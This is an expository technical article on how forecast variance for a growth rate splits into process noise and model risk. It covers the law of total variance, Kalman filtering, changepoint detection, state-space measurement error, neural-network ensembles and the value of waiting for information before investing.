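# Process noise and model risk in the forecast of a learned growth rate

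## What the variance of a growth forecast is made of

The value of a share portfolio and the number of infections early in an epidemic both tend to grow by a proportion of what is already there. Forecasters therefore usually work with the logarithm of such a quantity, because a steady percentage rise then becomes a straight line. The growth rate is the change in the logarithm from one period to the next, and the simplest model of it adds a random shock to a constant:

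log X(t+1) = log X(t) + μ + ε(t+1)

X is the growing quantity, μ (the drift) is its long-run mean growth rate, and ε is a shock with mean zero and variance σ², independent of every earlier shock. This model, a geometric random walk with drift, is crude but has many uses. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond applied it to technology costs to work out how forecast errors should widen with the horizon. They gave each technology its own drift and noise level.

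A growth forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The first is process noise, the randomness of future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. Many authors call this aleatoric uncertainty. The second is parameter uncertainty, the doubt about μ. The forecaster has to estimate μ from past growth, and the shocks in that record push the estimate an unknown distance from the true value. Parameter uncertainty is a form of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

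Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a Swahili word. A coin is as likely to land heads as tails, and no research will change that. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but can look it up. Similarly, another ten years of growth records will improve the estimate of μ but will not reduce the shocks of the following year. Anyone who could postpone a decision therefore has reason to ask how much of the uncertainty is of each kind.

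The variance of a growth forecast should include both process noise and model risk. In *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, Pastor and Stambaugh (2009) distinguish the "true variance" of an outcome, which is conditional on the parameters, from its predictive variance, which is conditional only on the data. Investors never know the parameters, so the predictive variance is the one that matters for a portfolio. It is also the larger of the two on average.

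### The law of total variance

A standard identity of probability theory, the law of total variance, divides the predictive variance into its parts. Let Y be the future outcome and θ the unknown parameters, with every probability taken after seeing the data:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term, the process noise, is the variance Y would have if θ were known, averaged over the values θ might have. The second term, the parameter uncertainty, is the variance of the mean of Y across those values of θ.

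The proof uses m(θ), the mean of Y given θ. The average variance of Y given θ is E[Y²] − E[m(θ)²], and the variance of the means is E[m(θ)²] − E[Y]². When these are added, the E[m(θ)²] terms cancel, leaving E[Y²] − E[Y]², which is the variance of Y. The proof doesn't require a normal distribution or a particular kind of parameter.

Actuaries have older names for the two terms. The Society of Actuaries' textbook chapter *Credibility* calls the first the expected value of the process variance and the second the variance of the hypothetical means. In insurance, the first arises because even a driver with a known accident rate has good and bad years, and the second because the insurer does not know each driver's rate. The chapter's example uses a hundred dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. A friend picks one at random and rolls it. The variance of a roll once the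 type is known averages 2.15, weighted by how common each type is. The three types have means of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the variance of those means, with the same weights, is 0.45. The total is 2.60, which matches the variance calculated directly from the probability of each possible roll.

### Growth over several periods

Now apply the law to growth over k periods. Total growth is kμ plus the sum of k shocks. For a given μ its mean is kμ and its variance is kσ², since the variances of independent shocks add. Averaging over beliefs about μ leaves kσ² unchanged. The mean, however, depends on μ, and if v is the variance of the forecaster's belief about μ, then the variance of kμ is k²v. Hence:

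Var(growth over k periods) = kσ² + k²v

The two terms grow at different speeds because shocks partly cancel over time, while an error in μ enters every period with the same sign. The typical size of the accumulated noise therefore rises only with the square root of k. The accumulated error from μ rises in proportion to k, so its variance rises with k². For example, a forecaster who sets μ too high by 0.02 is out by 0.02 after one period, 0.20 after ten and 0.80 after forty.

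The dice example shows where the k² in the growth formula comes from. Rolling one randomly chosen die twice gives a total with variance 2 × 2.15 + 4 × 0.45 = 6.1. Rolling two independently chosen dice once each gives a total with variance 2 × 2.15 + 2 × 0.45 = 5.2. The process variance is the same in both cases, but the second total varies less because two independent unknown means can partly offset each other, while a single unknown mean is counted twice. The k² therefore depends on μ staying constant. If μ took a new independent value each period, the second term would be kv and would never overtake the first just because the horizon lengthened. A slowly changing μ falls somewhere between these two cases.

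It is easy to lose sight of all this by looking at averages. Dividing total growth by k gives the average growth rate, and dividing its variance by k² gives:

Var(average growth over k periods) = σ²/k + v

The noise term in this expression shrinks as the horizon lengthens, while the error in μ stays the same. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the same expression, in actuarial terms, for a policyholder's average loss. The common remark that luck evens out in the long run is therefore right about the average rate, although it leaves out v, and wrong about the level the quantity will reach. Pastor and Stambaugh use a third scaling, variance per period, which is σ² + kv. It grows without limit as k rises, but would be constant if μ were known.

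How large is v? The full answer is a matter of estimation, but one case is simple enough to serve as a benchmark. Suppose the forecaster knows σ², has watched n periods of growth and began with a flat prior, meaning no view about μ before the data came in. Then v = σ²/n, the squared standard error of an average. The variance of total growth becomes kσ²(1 + k/n), and parameter uncertainty accounts for this share of it:

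parameter share = k/(n + k)

σ has dropped out. A noisier process makes the future harder to foresee and the past harder to read, in the same proportion, so the division depends only on how far ahead one looks compared with how far back one can see. At k = n the two halves are equal. The square root of kσ²(1 + k/n) is also the forecast standard deviation that *Prediction intervals*, a section of Rob Hyndman's forecasting textbook, lists for the drift method, so the result does not belong to Bayesians alone.

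With σ = 0.10, or shocks of roughly 10% a period, and a record of n = 20, σ² is 0.01 and v is 0.0005. The last two columns of the table express the variances as 95% ranges, assuming normal shocks. A factor of 2, for example, would mean a range from half the median forecast to twice the median.

| Periods ahead, k | Noise, kσ² | Parameter, k²v | Total | Parameter share | 95% factor, noise only | 95% factor, both |
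|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 5% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 33% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 67% | 3.5 | 8.6 |

Treating the estimate of μ as exact makes almost no difference to a forecast one period ahead. At forty periods, it puts the upper end of the range at three and a half times the median, when it should be more than eight times. Twenty further periods of data would halve v and reduce the total variance at k = 40 from 1.20 to 0.80, but no amount of data would reduce it below 0.40.

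The first row of the table goes some way to explaining why parameter uncertainty so often gets left out. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, work through the normal case for a single future observation and remark that the noise term dominates. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, notes that parameter uncertainty shrinks like 1/n while the overall uncertainty of a prediction does not, so that with plenty of data one may often plug in the best estimate and carry on. Both points are correct for a fixed horizon. They fail when k is comparable to n, and long-range growth forecasts are usually in that position. Even with 206 years of US stock returns, Pastor and Stambaugh calculate, an investor looking 50 years ahead should add about a quarter to the variance on account of not knowing μ. (This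 is for the simple model with a constant μ.)

Outside knowledge of μ also lowers v. If the forecaster starts with a normal prior of variance τ², the formula Chaudhuri and colleagues use gives v = 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²), which is always below σ²/n. In the example, a prior standard deviation of 0.02 would act like 25 extra periods of data and cut the parameter share at k = 40 from 67% to 47%. However, the forecaster may not have grounds for such a prior.

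All these variances refer to the logarithm. Converting the forecast back to the level of X changes the mean as well as the width of the range, because exponentiating gives fast-growth outcomes extra weight in the mean. At k = 40 in the example, doubt about μ alone raises the expected level of X by about half and leaves the median unchanged. Cairns (1995), in *Uncertainty in the Modelling Process*, found that in a model of an accumulating investment, parameter uncertainty made both the mean and the variance of the final sum infinite. The tails were so fat that extreme growth rates, though improbable, dominated the mean. An infinite variance can't be meaningfully divided into shares, which is a good reason to do the division on the log scale.

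### When the growth law is also in doubt

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows growth has a constant mean and is unsure only of its value. Often the form of the growth law is also uncertain. Growth may be exponential, speeding up, or about to level off. This is model-form uncertainty, which Draper calls structural uncertainty. Together with parameter uncertainty, it makes up model risk.

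The law of total variance handles it by a second application. Let M stand for the growth law, with a probability attached to each candidate after seeing the data. Split the variance across candidates first, and then split the variance within each candidate as before:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ, M)] + E[Var(E[Y | θ, M] | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the process noise, averaged over parameters and laws. The middle term is the parameter variance within each law, averaged over the laws. The last term is the variance between the laws' central forecasts.

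An example with two candidate laws shows how the last term behaves. With σ = 0.10 and n = 20 as before, one law has a constant growth rate and a probability of 0.8, and the other has a rate that rises by 0.002 every period and a probability of 0.2. Both start from the same rate and have the same noise variance and parameter variance. Ten periods ahead, their forecasts of total growth differ by 0.11, so the variance between them is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.11², or about 0.002, which is tiny compared with the noise variance of 0.10. Forty periods ahead, the forecasts differ by 1.64 and the variance between them is 0.43, slightly more than the noise variance. Eighty periods ahead, the variance between them is 6.7, compared with 0.8 for noise and 3.2 for the parameter. The difference between the forecasts grows roughly with k², so the variance between them grows roughly with k⁴.

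The acceleration would be hard to detect. With twenty observations this noisy, the standard error on a steady trend in the growth rate is about 0.004 per period, twice the acceleration itself. A forecaster could fit the constant-rate law, find nothing wrong with it and report a range that leaves out the largest part of the long-run uncertainty. Draper's main complaint is that analysts search the data for the best-fitting structure and then proceed as though they had known it all along. Doing so amounts to setting the last term to zero.

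Draper's example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. Under the reference scenario, the models' average for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. When Draper included the other scenarios and allowed for error in each individual forecast, the standard deviation rose to about $30. Around 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models within a scenario, and 20% from prediction error given the scenario and model.

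Those percentages depend partly on Draper's judgement. The Forum had not estimated prediction error, so Draper assumed a standard deviation equal to a quarter of each forecast. Over the range Draper considered, from 5% to 30%, the 20% share would run from about 1% to 26%. Draper also chose the weights on the scenarios. Even in the wider distribution, $13 fell just below the first percentile, so including the other components made the outcome less surprising but still unlikely. The firmer conclusion is that the published range contained only one of the three components, and the missing ones were not small.

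The three-part formula has two limits. First, it covers only the laws on the forecaster's list, and no list is complete. Draper points out that for just ten yes-or-no observations the space of all possible models has more than a thousand dimensions, far too many for the data to determine. Second, the split can depend on the order of conditioning. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the total and the noise term are the same whichever unknown one conditions on first, but the other two terms may differ. For growth laws, the order used above is the natural one, because a parameter has meaning only within a particular law. When neither unknown depends on the other for its meaning, their separate shares depend partly on which one the forecaster chooses to condition on first.

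### What belongs in σ²

In practice σ² is the scatter that remains around a fitted growth law, and some of it may be error from a poorly chosen law rather than process noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives an extreme example from engineering, where fast statistical models stand in for slow computer simulations. The simulations are deterministic, but the fitted models still have a residual variance, which the paper treats as model error and lists separately. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as working labels for the two variance terms, which reflects, in a mild form, wider doubts about whether the division is real.

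Measurement error is the gap between the recorded value of X and the true one, as when a survey misses an animal or a batch of case reports arrives late. A real shock changes the base for all later growth, while a measurement error changes only the record. An actuarial paper, *The Credibility of the Overall Rate Indication* (2021), models the two separately. Its underlying expected loss follows a random walk with drift, and each data point has a separate, independent error.

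*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) instead groups random sensor noise with natural variability as aleatory uncertainty, and counts a systematic bias in the data as epistemic. That is reasonable for predicting the next reading, but it causes trouble for growth over many periods, because sensor noise and natural variability accumulate differently. If each record carries an independent error of variance r on the log scale, recorded growth over k periods has variance kσ² + 2r for a given μ. The error term is 2r for any k because recorded growth depends only on the first and last records.

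Suppose the true σ is 0.10 and each record has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measured growth from one record to the next then has a variance of 0.015, a third of which is measurement error. A forecaster who treats all of it as process noise will project a noise variance of 0.60 over forty periods instead of 0.40, and will estimate v at 0.00075 when it should be close to 0.0005. The total forecast variance is then 1.8 instead of about 1.2. The series offers a clue to the mistake, because a record that is too high makes growth look too fast in one period and too slow in the next, a pattern that independent shocks do not produce.

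## How process noise and model risk are estimated

The forecast formulas take σ² and v as given, but a forecaster must estimate both from the same record of past growth. If μ never changes and the record is exact, this takes a few lines of algebra. Estimation is harder when μ drifts or jumps, when the record contains errors, or when a neural network replaces the growth law.

### A constant growth rate

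Start with σ² known. The forecaster's belief about μ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and then a period with growth g goes by. The new belief is also normal, with:

K = v/(v + σ²)

new mean = m + K(g − m)

new variance = (1 − K)v

K is the share of the surprise, g − m, that the forecaster attributes to error in the belief about μ, with the rest attributed to luck. If the belief has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05, and σ is 0.10, then K is 0.2. Observing growth of 0.15 moves the mean from 0.05 to 0.07 and reduces the variance from 0.0025 to 0.0020. The prior is conjugate, meaning that updating produces a distribution of the same family, so the result for one period can serve as the prior for the next.

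The forecast of growth in the next period has mean m and variance v + σ², where v is the model risk and σ² the noise. StatLect's *Normal distribution Bayesian estimation* shows that the same formula applies before and after the data arrive, with the posterior mean and variance replacing the prior ones. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) works through the case of a straight line with unknown slope and intercept. The forecast variance is again a parameter term plus a noise term, and far from the data the parameter term grows with the square of the distance, much as k²v grows with the square of k.

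In this case, v falls by the same amount whatever the value of g. It would be 0.0020 after growth of either 0.15 or −0.60, although the second is more than five standard deviations from what the forecaster expected. Because σ² is fixed in advance, the forecaster can't infer from even an extreme observation that the process is noisier than assumed.

When σ² is unknown, the forecaster estimates it by s², the sample variance of past growth. With the usual vague prior, total growth over k periods then follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on k times the average growth rate, with squared scale ks²(1 + k/n). This is the earlier formula with s² in place of σ² and fatter tails. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, collects the general versions and warns that books parameterise the priors in different ways. With twenty periods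 of data, the fatter tails make little difference, since a 95% range extends 2.09 scale units either side of the centre instead of 1.96. With five periods it extends 2.78 units, and with three the forecast variance is infinite.

Not knowing σ² multiplies the noise term and the parameter term by the same factor, (n − 1)/(n − 3), so the parameter share is still k/(n + k). Doubt about σ² is also a kind of model risk, but the variance split counts only disagreement about the mean. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two candidate models with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4. The variance split puts model risk at zero because the means agree, while a split based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, does not. An assessment of extreme outcomes should therefore use the whole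 forecast distribution as well as the two variances.

### Why finer data sharpen σ² but not μ

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that replacing annual figures with daily ones does not improve the estimate of μ. If a record covers n years and contains N readings, the estimate of μ has variance σ²/n, so its standard error is σ/√n, which does not depend on N. The estimate of σ² has a variance of about 2σ⁴/N, so it does improve as the readings become more frequent.

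Average growth is the last log value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the readings in between cancel. The estimate of σ² adds up squared changes, which don't cancel, so each extra reading contributes to the estimate.

Merton's data covered the US stock market from 1926 to 1978, when the annual standard deviation of returns averaged 20.4%. Fifty-two years of such returns give μ a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, whether the data are annual or daily. Reducing that error to one point would take more than 400 years of data. If σ² were constant, its estimate would have an error of about 20% with annual data but about 1% with daily data, a ratio Merton puts at roughly nineteen.

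In practice, finer sampling improves the variance estimate only up to a point. Merton gives the example of a stock whose last trade took place an hour before the time its newspaper closing price was supposed to represent. The missing hour biases the variance estimate by 0.6% over a week, but by 16.7% over a six-hour trading day. The problem is worse for a whole index, because many of the closing prices are stale. Merton estimated that squared daily changes in the New York Stock Exchange index captured only about 59% of the true variance, and he corrected for the shortfall.

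Measurement error sets a similar limit elsewhere. In the earlier example, recording errors made up a third of the measured variance. If those periods were years, monthly data would raise the share to 86%, since a month has a twelfth of a year's process noise but the same recording error.

For financial data, process noise is easier to estimate than model risk, and a forecaster can track it as it changes. Merton's four-year averages of the monthly variance, for example, fell from 0.0174 in 1930–34 to 0.0011 in 1962–66. Model risk depends almost entirely on how many years of history the forecaster assumes share the same μ.

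### A growth rate that drifts

Suppose that μ takes a small random step every period, with variance W:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + w(t+1)

The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which alternates two steps. The predict step leaves the mean at m and raises the variance from v to P = v + W, because μ may have moved since the last observation. The update step is the one above with P in place of v:

K = P/(P + σ²)

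new mean = m + K(g − m)

new v = (1 − K)P = Pσ²/(P + σ²)

Each observation reduces the variance and each step of drift adds W back. The two balance when P = Pσ²/(P + σ²) + W. Multiplying through by P + σ² and cancelling gives:

P² − WP − Wσ² = 0

The positive solution is P = (W + √(W² + 4Wσ²))/2. With σ² = 0.01 and W = 0.0001, P is 0.00105, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* gives the general theorem that the variance converges to a fixed value from any starting point if the observations reflect the drifting quantity and the noise reaches it. Both conditions hold here whenever W is above zero.

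For each of the two cases, the table shows the standard deviation of the forecaster's belief about μ in the next period, in percentage points. Both cases start from a flat prior.

| Periods observed | μ constant | μ drifts, W = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

After twenty periods, a longer record barely improves the precision of the estimate of μ. In the steady state, a record of any length gives the same precision as 10.5 observations of a constant rate, because older growth is little help in estimating the current μ.

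Drift also changes the split for longer forecasts, because future steps in μ would be unpredictable even to someone who knew today's μ exactly. They belong to the noise. The variance of growth over k periods becomes:

kσ² + k²v + W × k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6

At k = 40, with the filter in its steady state, the three terms are 0.40, 1.52 and 2.21. They total 4.1, compared with 1.2 for a constant μ and twenty periods of data. The parameter share falls from 67% to 37% because model risk nearly doubles in absolute terms while the noise rises more than sixfold, mostly from a W that is barely noticeable from one period to the next.

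A discount factor δ, a number slightly below one, is a convenient alternative to specifying W, though it is no easier to justify. Instead of adding W in the predict step, forecasters divide v by δ. In the steady state v is then (1 − δ)σ², and each observation counts δ times as much as the one after it. A δ of 0.905 reproduces the example above and gives growth from twenty periods ago about 14% of the weight of the latest figure.

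### A growth rate that jumps

Both methods suit gradual change. In the filter's steady state, K is 0.095, so after a sudden jump in μ the estimate takes seven periods to close half the gap. The reported v doesn't rise during that time.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, deal with jumps by tracking the run length, the number of periods since the last change. For every possible run length, their algorithm keeps a separate probability distribution over the parameters, based only on the data since that change. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability density that run length's forecast gave the observation. It then moves a fraction 1 − H of each result to a run one period longer and the remaining H to a run length of zero, and rescales the probabilities to add to one. The hazard rate, H, is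 the prior probability of a change in any period. If changes are equally likely at any time and come once every λ periods on average, H is 1/λ.

The forecast is a mixture of the forecasts for each run length, weighted by the run-length probabilities. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) recommends this mixture to make predictions robust to change-points. As in the formula for an uncertain growth law, the mixture's variance has three parts: noise, parameter variance within each run length, and variance between the run lengths' mean forecasts. Here the run lengths replace the candidate laws.

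For example, suppose only two run lengths are still plausible. A run of twenty periods has a probability of 0.6 and implies μ = 0.05, with v = 0.0005. A run of two periods has a probability of 0.4 and implies μ = 0.20, with v = 0.005. The average parameter variance is 0.0023 and the variance between the two means is 0.0054. Model risk for the next period is their sum, 0.0077, which is fifteen times its value for the twenty-period run alone. The noise is still 0.01. Unlike the simple filter, this method lets a surprising observation widen the forecast. In Adams and MacKay's analysis of 4,050 magnetic-response readings taken while drilling a well, the predictive variance also rose immediately after each change.

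In another test they used daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975. They fixed the mean return at zero and let only the variance jump. This was sensible given Merton's result, since three years of daily data provide a good deal of information about σ² but very little about μ.

The method requires judgements about the hazard rate and the prior, which the data may not settle. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 readings for the well and the stock index, and to 1,000 weeks for a century of coal-mining disasters. The prior matters because the algorithm treats the new parameters as independent of the old ones and so starts again from the prior at every change. Long-range forecasts must also allow for future changes. With λ = 250, there is about a 15% chance of at least one change in the next forty periods.

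### When the record contains errors

A state-space model has one equation for how the true quantity changes and another for how the recorded value differs from it. For growth, the true log value follows a random walk with drift μ and noise variance σ², and each recorded log value is the true one plus an independent error of variance r. The Kalman filter estimates the true value from the records, and the forecaster chooses μ, σ² and r to make the observed series as probable as possible.

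The method distinguishes σ² from r by using the negative correlation that errors create between recorded growth in neighbouring periods. The variance of recorded growth is σ² + 2r, and the covariance between growth in one period and the next is −r. With σ = 0.10 and errors of 0.05, this implies a correlation of −1/6. With twenty growth figures, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.22, which is too large to distinguish −1/6 from zero. It would take around 140 periods for the correlation to be two standard errors from zero.

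Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, measured how much estimates of the true states worsen when the model's parameters must also be estimated. They simulated 200 series of 100 observations for each of seven levels of process noise, with a measurement error of 0.1 throughout. They estimated the states of each series twice, first with the true parameters and then with parameters fitted to the series. In 29.6% of the simulations, fitting the parameters increased the error in the state estimates by more than 50%. The worst cases were those in which measurement error far exceeded process noise, which is when people most need a state-space model.

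The likelihood in these cases was often flat or had two peaks. Many fits estimated the measurement error as near zero, so the model followed the record almost exactly and treated its errors as real changes. Lengthening the series to 500 observations helped but did not eliminate the problem. Fixing the measurement error at its true value reduced the 29.6% to 5.0%. Bayesian fits had single-peaked posteriors but were still biased.

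Auger-Méthé and colleagues used a process in which each state was 0.7 times the previous one plus noise, which is not quite the growth model used here. They found the problems milder, but still present, for a random walk. They also cite work on exponentially growing populations in which the trend, the counterpart of μ, was often estimated well. The division of the scatter between process noise and measurement error is more doubtful, and it matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk.

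The best remedy is information from outside the series. If surveyors count a population several times on each visit, the spread of the counts gives a direct estimate of r, and Auger-Méthé and colleagues note that this may help more than extra years of monitoring. Without such information, they suggest simulating many series from the fitted model and refitting the model to each one. The spread of the refitted parameters measures model risk, which a forecast from a single maximum-likelihood fit leaves out.

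Estimating W has the same difficulty, because shocks to growth hide the drift in μ as measurement error hides an animal's movements. In the example above, σ is ten times the standard deviation of the drift, the same ratio as in the hardest of these simulations. The floor of 3.2 percentage points is exact for a given W, but a short series gives only a rough estimate of W.

### Ensembles of neural networks

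When growth depends on many inputs in an unknown way, forecasters often fit a neural network instead of a formula. A network that outputs only a single number gives no estimate of process noise or model risk. Forecasters therefore usually have the network output a mean and a variance for each forecast, and train several copies on the same data from different random starting points. The average of the variances estimates the process noise, and the variance of the means estimates the model risk. This is the law of total variance again, with equal weight on each network.

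But the differences between the networks may be smaller than their error. In one of Chen and Yu's experiments, where the true curve and the true noise were known, they compared an ensemble with two methods that draw many versions of a single network at random. With 100 training points, one of those two methods, Bayes by Backprop, gave the lowest estimate of model risk of the three. Nearly all its versions missed a peak in the curve, so the squared error of its average prediction was about twenty times its estimated model risk. The error was counted as noise instead, which the method estimated at 11.1 when the true value was 3.1. With 1,000 points, the noise estimate fell to 3.3.

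Shared errors are worse outside the range of the training data, where a long-range growth forecast usually lies. After training on inputs from 0 to 10, all three methods gave 90% ranges that contained only 30–35% of the outcomes for inputs between 10 and 15. Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, also found that ensembles' predicted variance often rose less than their errors for inputs outside the training range.

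Forecasting many periods ahead adds a complication because the network's prediction for one period becomes its input for the next. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this in systems that learn to act partly from simulated experience. The usual scheme picks a network at random at each step, draws an outcome from its forecast and repeats. The simulated paths then spread out more than real ones, because the choice of network adds variation absent from the real environment and the errors compound. Frauenknecht and colleagues estimate how much of the variation is due to model error, remove that part from each step and stop the simulation once too much error has built up.

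Removing model error is right for their purpose of imitating the environment, but a forecaster needs to keep that error and should also avoid choosing a new network at every step. In the running example, drawing a new μ each period would let the errors cancel and give a total variance of 0.42 at forty periods instead of 1.20.

Some systems calculate the spread of a forecast directly instead of simulating paths. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) predict the motion of an off-road vehicle by repeatedly applying a Kalman-type predict step, with a neural network supplying the process noise for the terrain and speed. They state that the result covers only process noise, and suggest that an ensemble of such models could also account for model risk.

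### Testing an estimated split

Outcomes can show whether the total variance is about right, but not how much of it comes from process noise and how much from model risk. Testing the split requires changing one source of uncertainty and checking that the corresponding variance term changes.

One such test adds independent noise of variance τ² to every model's forecast. Chen and Yu point out that the noise term should then rise by τ² and the model term should not change. They state this as a consequence of the formula and did not test it experimentally. This prediction holds only if the noise affects just future outcomes. Adding noise to the training data as well makes μ harder to estimate. In the constant-rate case, doubling σ² in both the training data and future outcomes also doubles v.

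Another test is to add data, which should shrink the model term on average and leave the noise term near its true value. Chen and Yu tried this on a working wind turbine, using 50,530 records taken every ten minutes during 2018. They trained networks on the earliest 80% of the period and tested them on the last 10%. The networks estimated the turbine's power from its output over the previous 100 minutes and from recent and current wind speed. Chen and Yu compared using a tenth of the training records with using all of them, and repeated each fit five times.

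A second experiment kept all the training records but changed the inputs, comparing networks given only past power with networks also given wind speed. Adding wind speed should reduce the noise, because it explains some of the variation that past power does not. The table gives the change in each term.

| Method | Ten times the records: noise | Ten times the records: model | Adding wind speed: noise | Adding wind speed: model |
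|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +139% | −37% | −63% | −32% |
| MC-DropConnect | +22% | −41% | −48% | +15% |
| Bayes by Backprop | −27% | −98% | −59% | −40% |

The model term fell with more data for all three methods, as expected. The noise term also changed, more than doubling for the ensemble, even though the turbine and the inputs were the same. To find out why, Chen and Yu trained ensembles on the small and full sets from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps. The noise estimate was higher with the full set in all five repetitions. On the small set, longer training roughly halved the networks' errors on the training records but barely changed their errors on other records from the same period. Because the networks learn their variances from the training errors, they underestimated the noise. A milder form of this bias occurs in ordinary statistics,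 where fitting a mean to n observations and dividing the sum of squared deviations by n gives a variance that is slightly too low.

With the full set, the ensemble's total variance rose from 0.65 to 1.65 times the average squared error on the test records, so it went from underestimating the error to overestimating it. The ensemble's predictions of the power itself improved.

The 98% fall in the model term for Bayes by Backprop is also weak evidence that more data reduced model risk. The term fell by about as much with no new data when Chen and Yu kept a tenth of the records and trained four times as long. The share of test outcomes within its 90% ranges dropped from 95% to 85.5%. The model term can therefore shrink simply because training has made the sampled networks more alike.

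In the wind-speed experiment, the noise term fell by about half or more for every method, and the ensemble's 90% ranges became half as wide while still covering 95.5% of outcomes. Extending the power history from 100 minutes to six hours had little effect. The improvement relies on wind speed measured at the moment being estimated, which is not available ten minutes in advance. It also means that the "noise" depends on what the forecaster can measure, which comes up again in the dispute over whether the division between process noise and model risk is real.

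Chen and Yu also cite a benchmark of nineteen methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the estimated noise and model terms had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for nearly every method. Some correlation is expected, since a noisier process is also harder to learn, but one this high suggests that in many methods both terms measure something close to overall difficulty. Forecast accuracy does not reveal the problem either. In the experiment with the known curve, the three methods had almost the same forecast scores at 1,000 training points, yet MC-DropConnect's model term was nearly four times the ensemble's.

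## Investing now or waiting when a project's growth rate is unknown

The split between process noise and model risk matters in practice when an investor can delay investing. Waiting may remove some uncertainty, but it also postpones the project's earnings and gives rivals time to move first. The investor therefore needs to know how much the extra information would be worth.

### The value of one more observation

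An investor is deciding whether to accept a project that lasts one period. Its net gain, as a share of the money invested, is μ plus a random shock of variance σ², where μ is the average growth of such projects after all costs. The investor's belief about μ has mean 0.01 and variance v, so accepting the project yields 0.01 on average, while rejecting it yields nothing. Before deciding, the investor can wait for the results of n similar projects, which have the same μ but their own shocks.

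The results will change the investor's estimate of μ, and they are worth more the further they are likely to move it. Let s² be the variance of the future estimate as seen from today. By the law of total variance, today's variance v equals the variance that will remain after the observations plus s². Normal updating leaves a remaining variance of v(σ²/n)/(v + σ²/n), and subtracting this from v gives:

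s² = v²/(v + σ²/n)

Let M be the future estimate. The investor will accept the project if M is positive and reject it otherwise, so waiting yields the average of max(M, 0). Accepting now yields 0.01, which is also the average of M. The difference is the value of information, and it equals the average loss the investor avoids by rejecting the project when M turns out negative. For a normal distribution it comes to:

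value of information = s[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = 0.01/s

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) uses the same formulas to choose which of several uncertain options to sample next. Before costs, the value of information cannot be negative, because an investor can always ignore a result that changes nothing. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) derives this bound from Jensen's inequality.

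An investor in a familiar market may know μ fairly well, while one in a new market does not. Both can still expect a net gain of 0.01 with a predictive variance of 0.01.

| | Familiar market | New market |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty, v | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Process noise, σ² | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate after one result, s | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that one result reverses the decision | 16% | 42% |
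| Value of one result | 0.0008 | 0.0153 |
| Value of learning μ exactly | 0.0082 | 0.0235 |

If waiting for one result costs 0.005, the investor in the familiar market should accept the project at once, but the investor in the new market should wait. Waiting yields the investor in the new market 0.0203 on average after the cost of delay, about twice as much as accepting now. The forecast ranges are identical for both markets, so they can't be used to work out which investor should wait.

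Process noise weakens the case for waiting because it makes the results of other projects a poorer guide to μ. Suppose σ² in the new market were 0.045 instead of 0.005, with v unchanged. The predictive variance would be five times as large, leaving the investor far less sure of the outcome. But the value of one result would fall from 0.0153 to 0.0048, just below the cost of delay, so the investor should accept at once.

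Looking only one result ahead can understate the value of waiting. In the familiar market, two results are worth 0.0018, more than twice as much as one, because a single noisy result rarely changes the decision. Ten results are worth 0.0050, so waiting for them would just break even if the delay cost 0.005 in total, but would never be worthwhile at 0.005 per result. In the new market, most of the benefit comes from the first result. Committing in advance to a second would add only 0.003, although a second would be worth waiting for if the first left the estimate close to zero.

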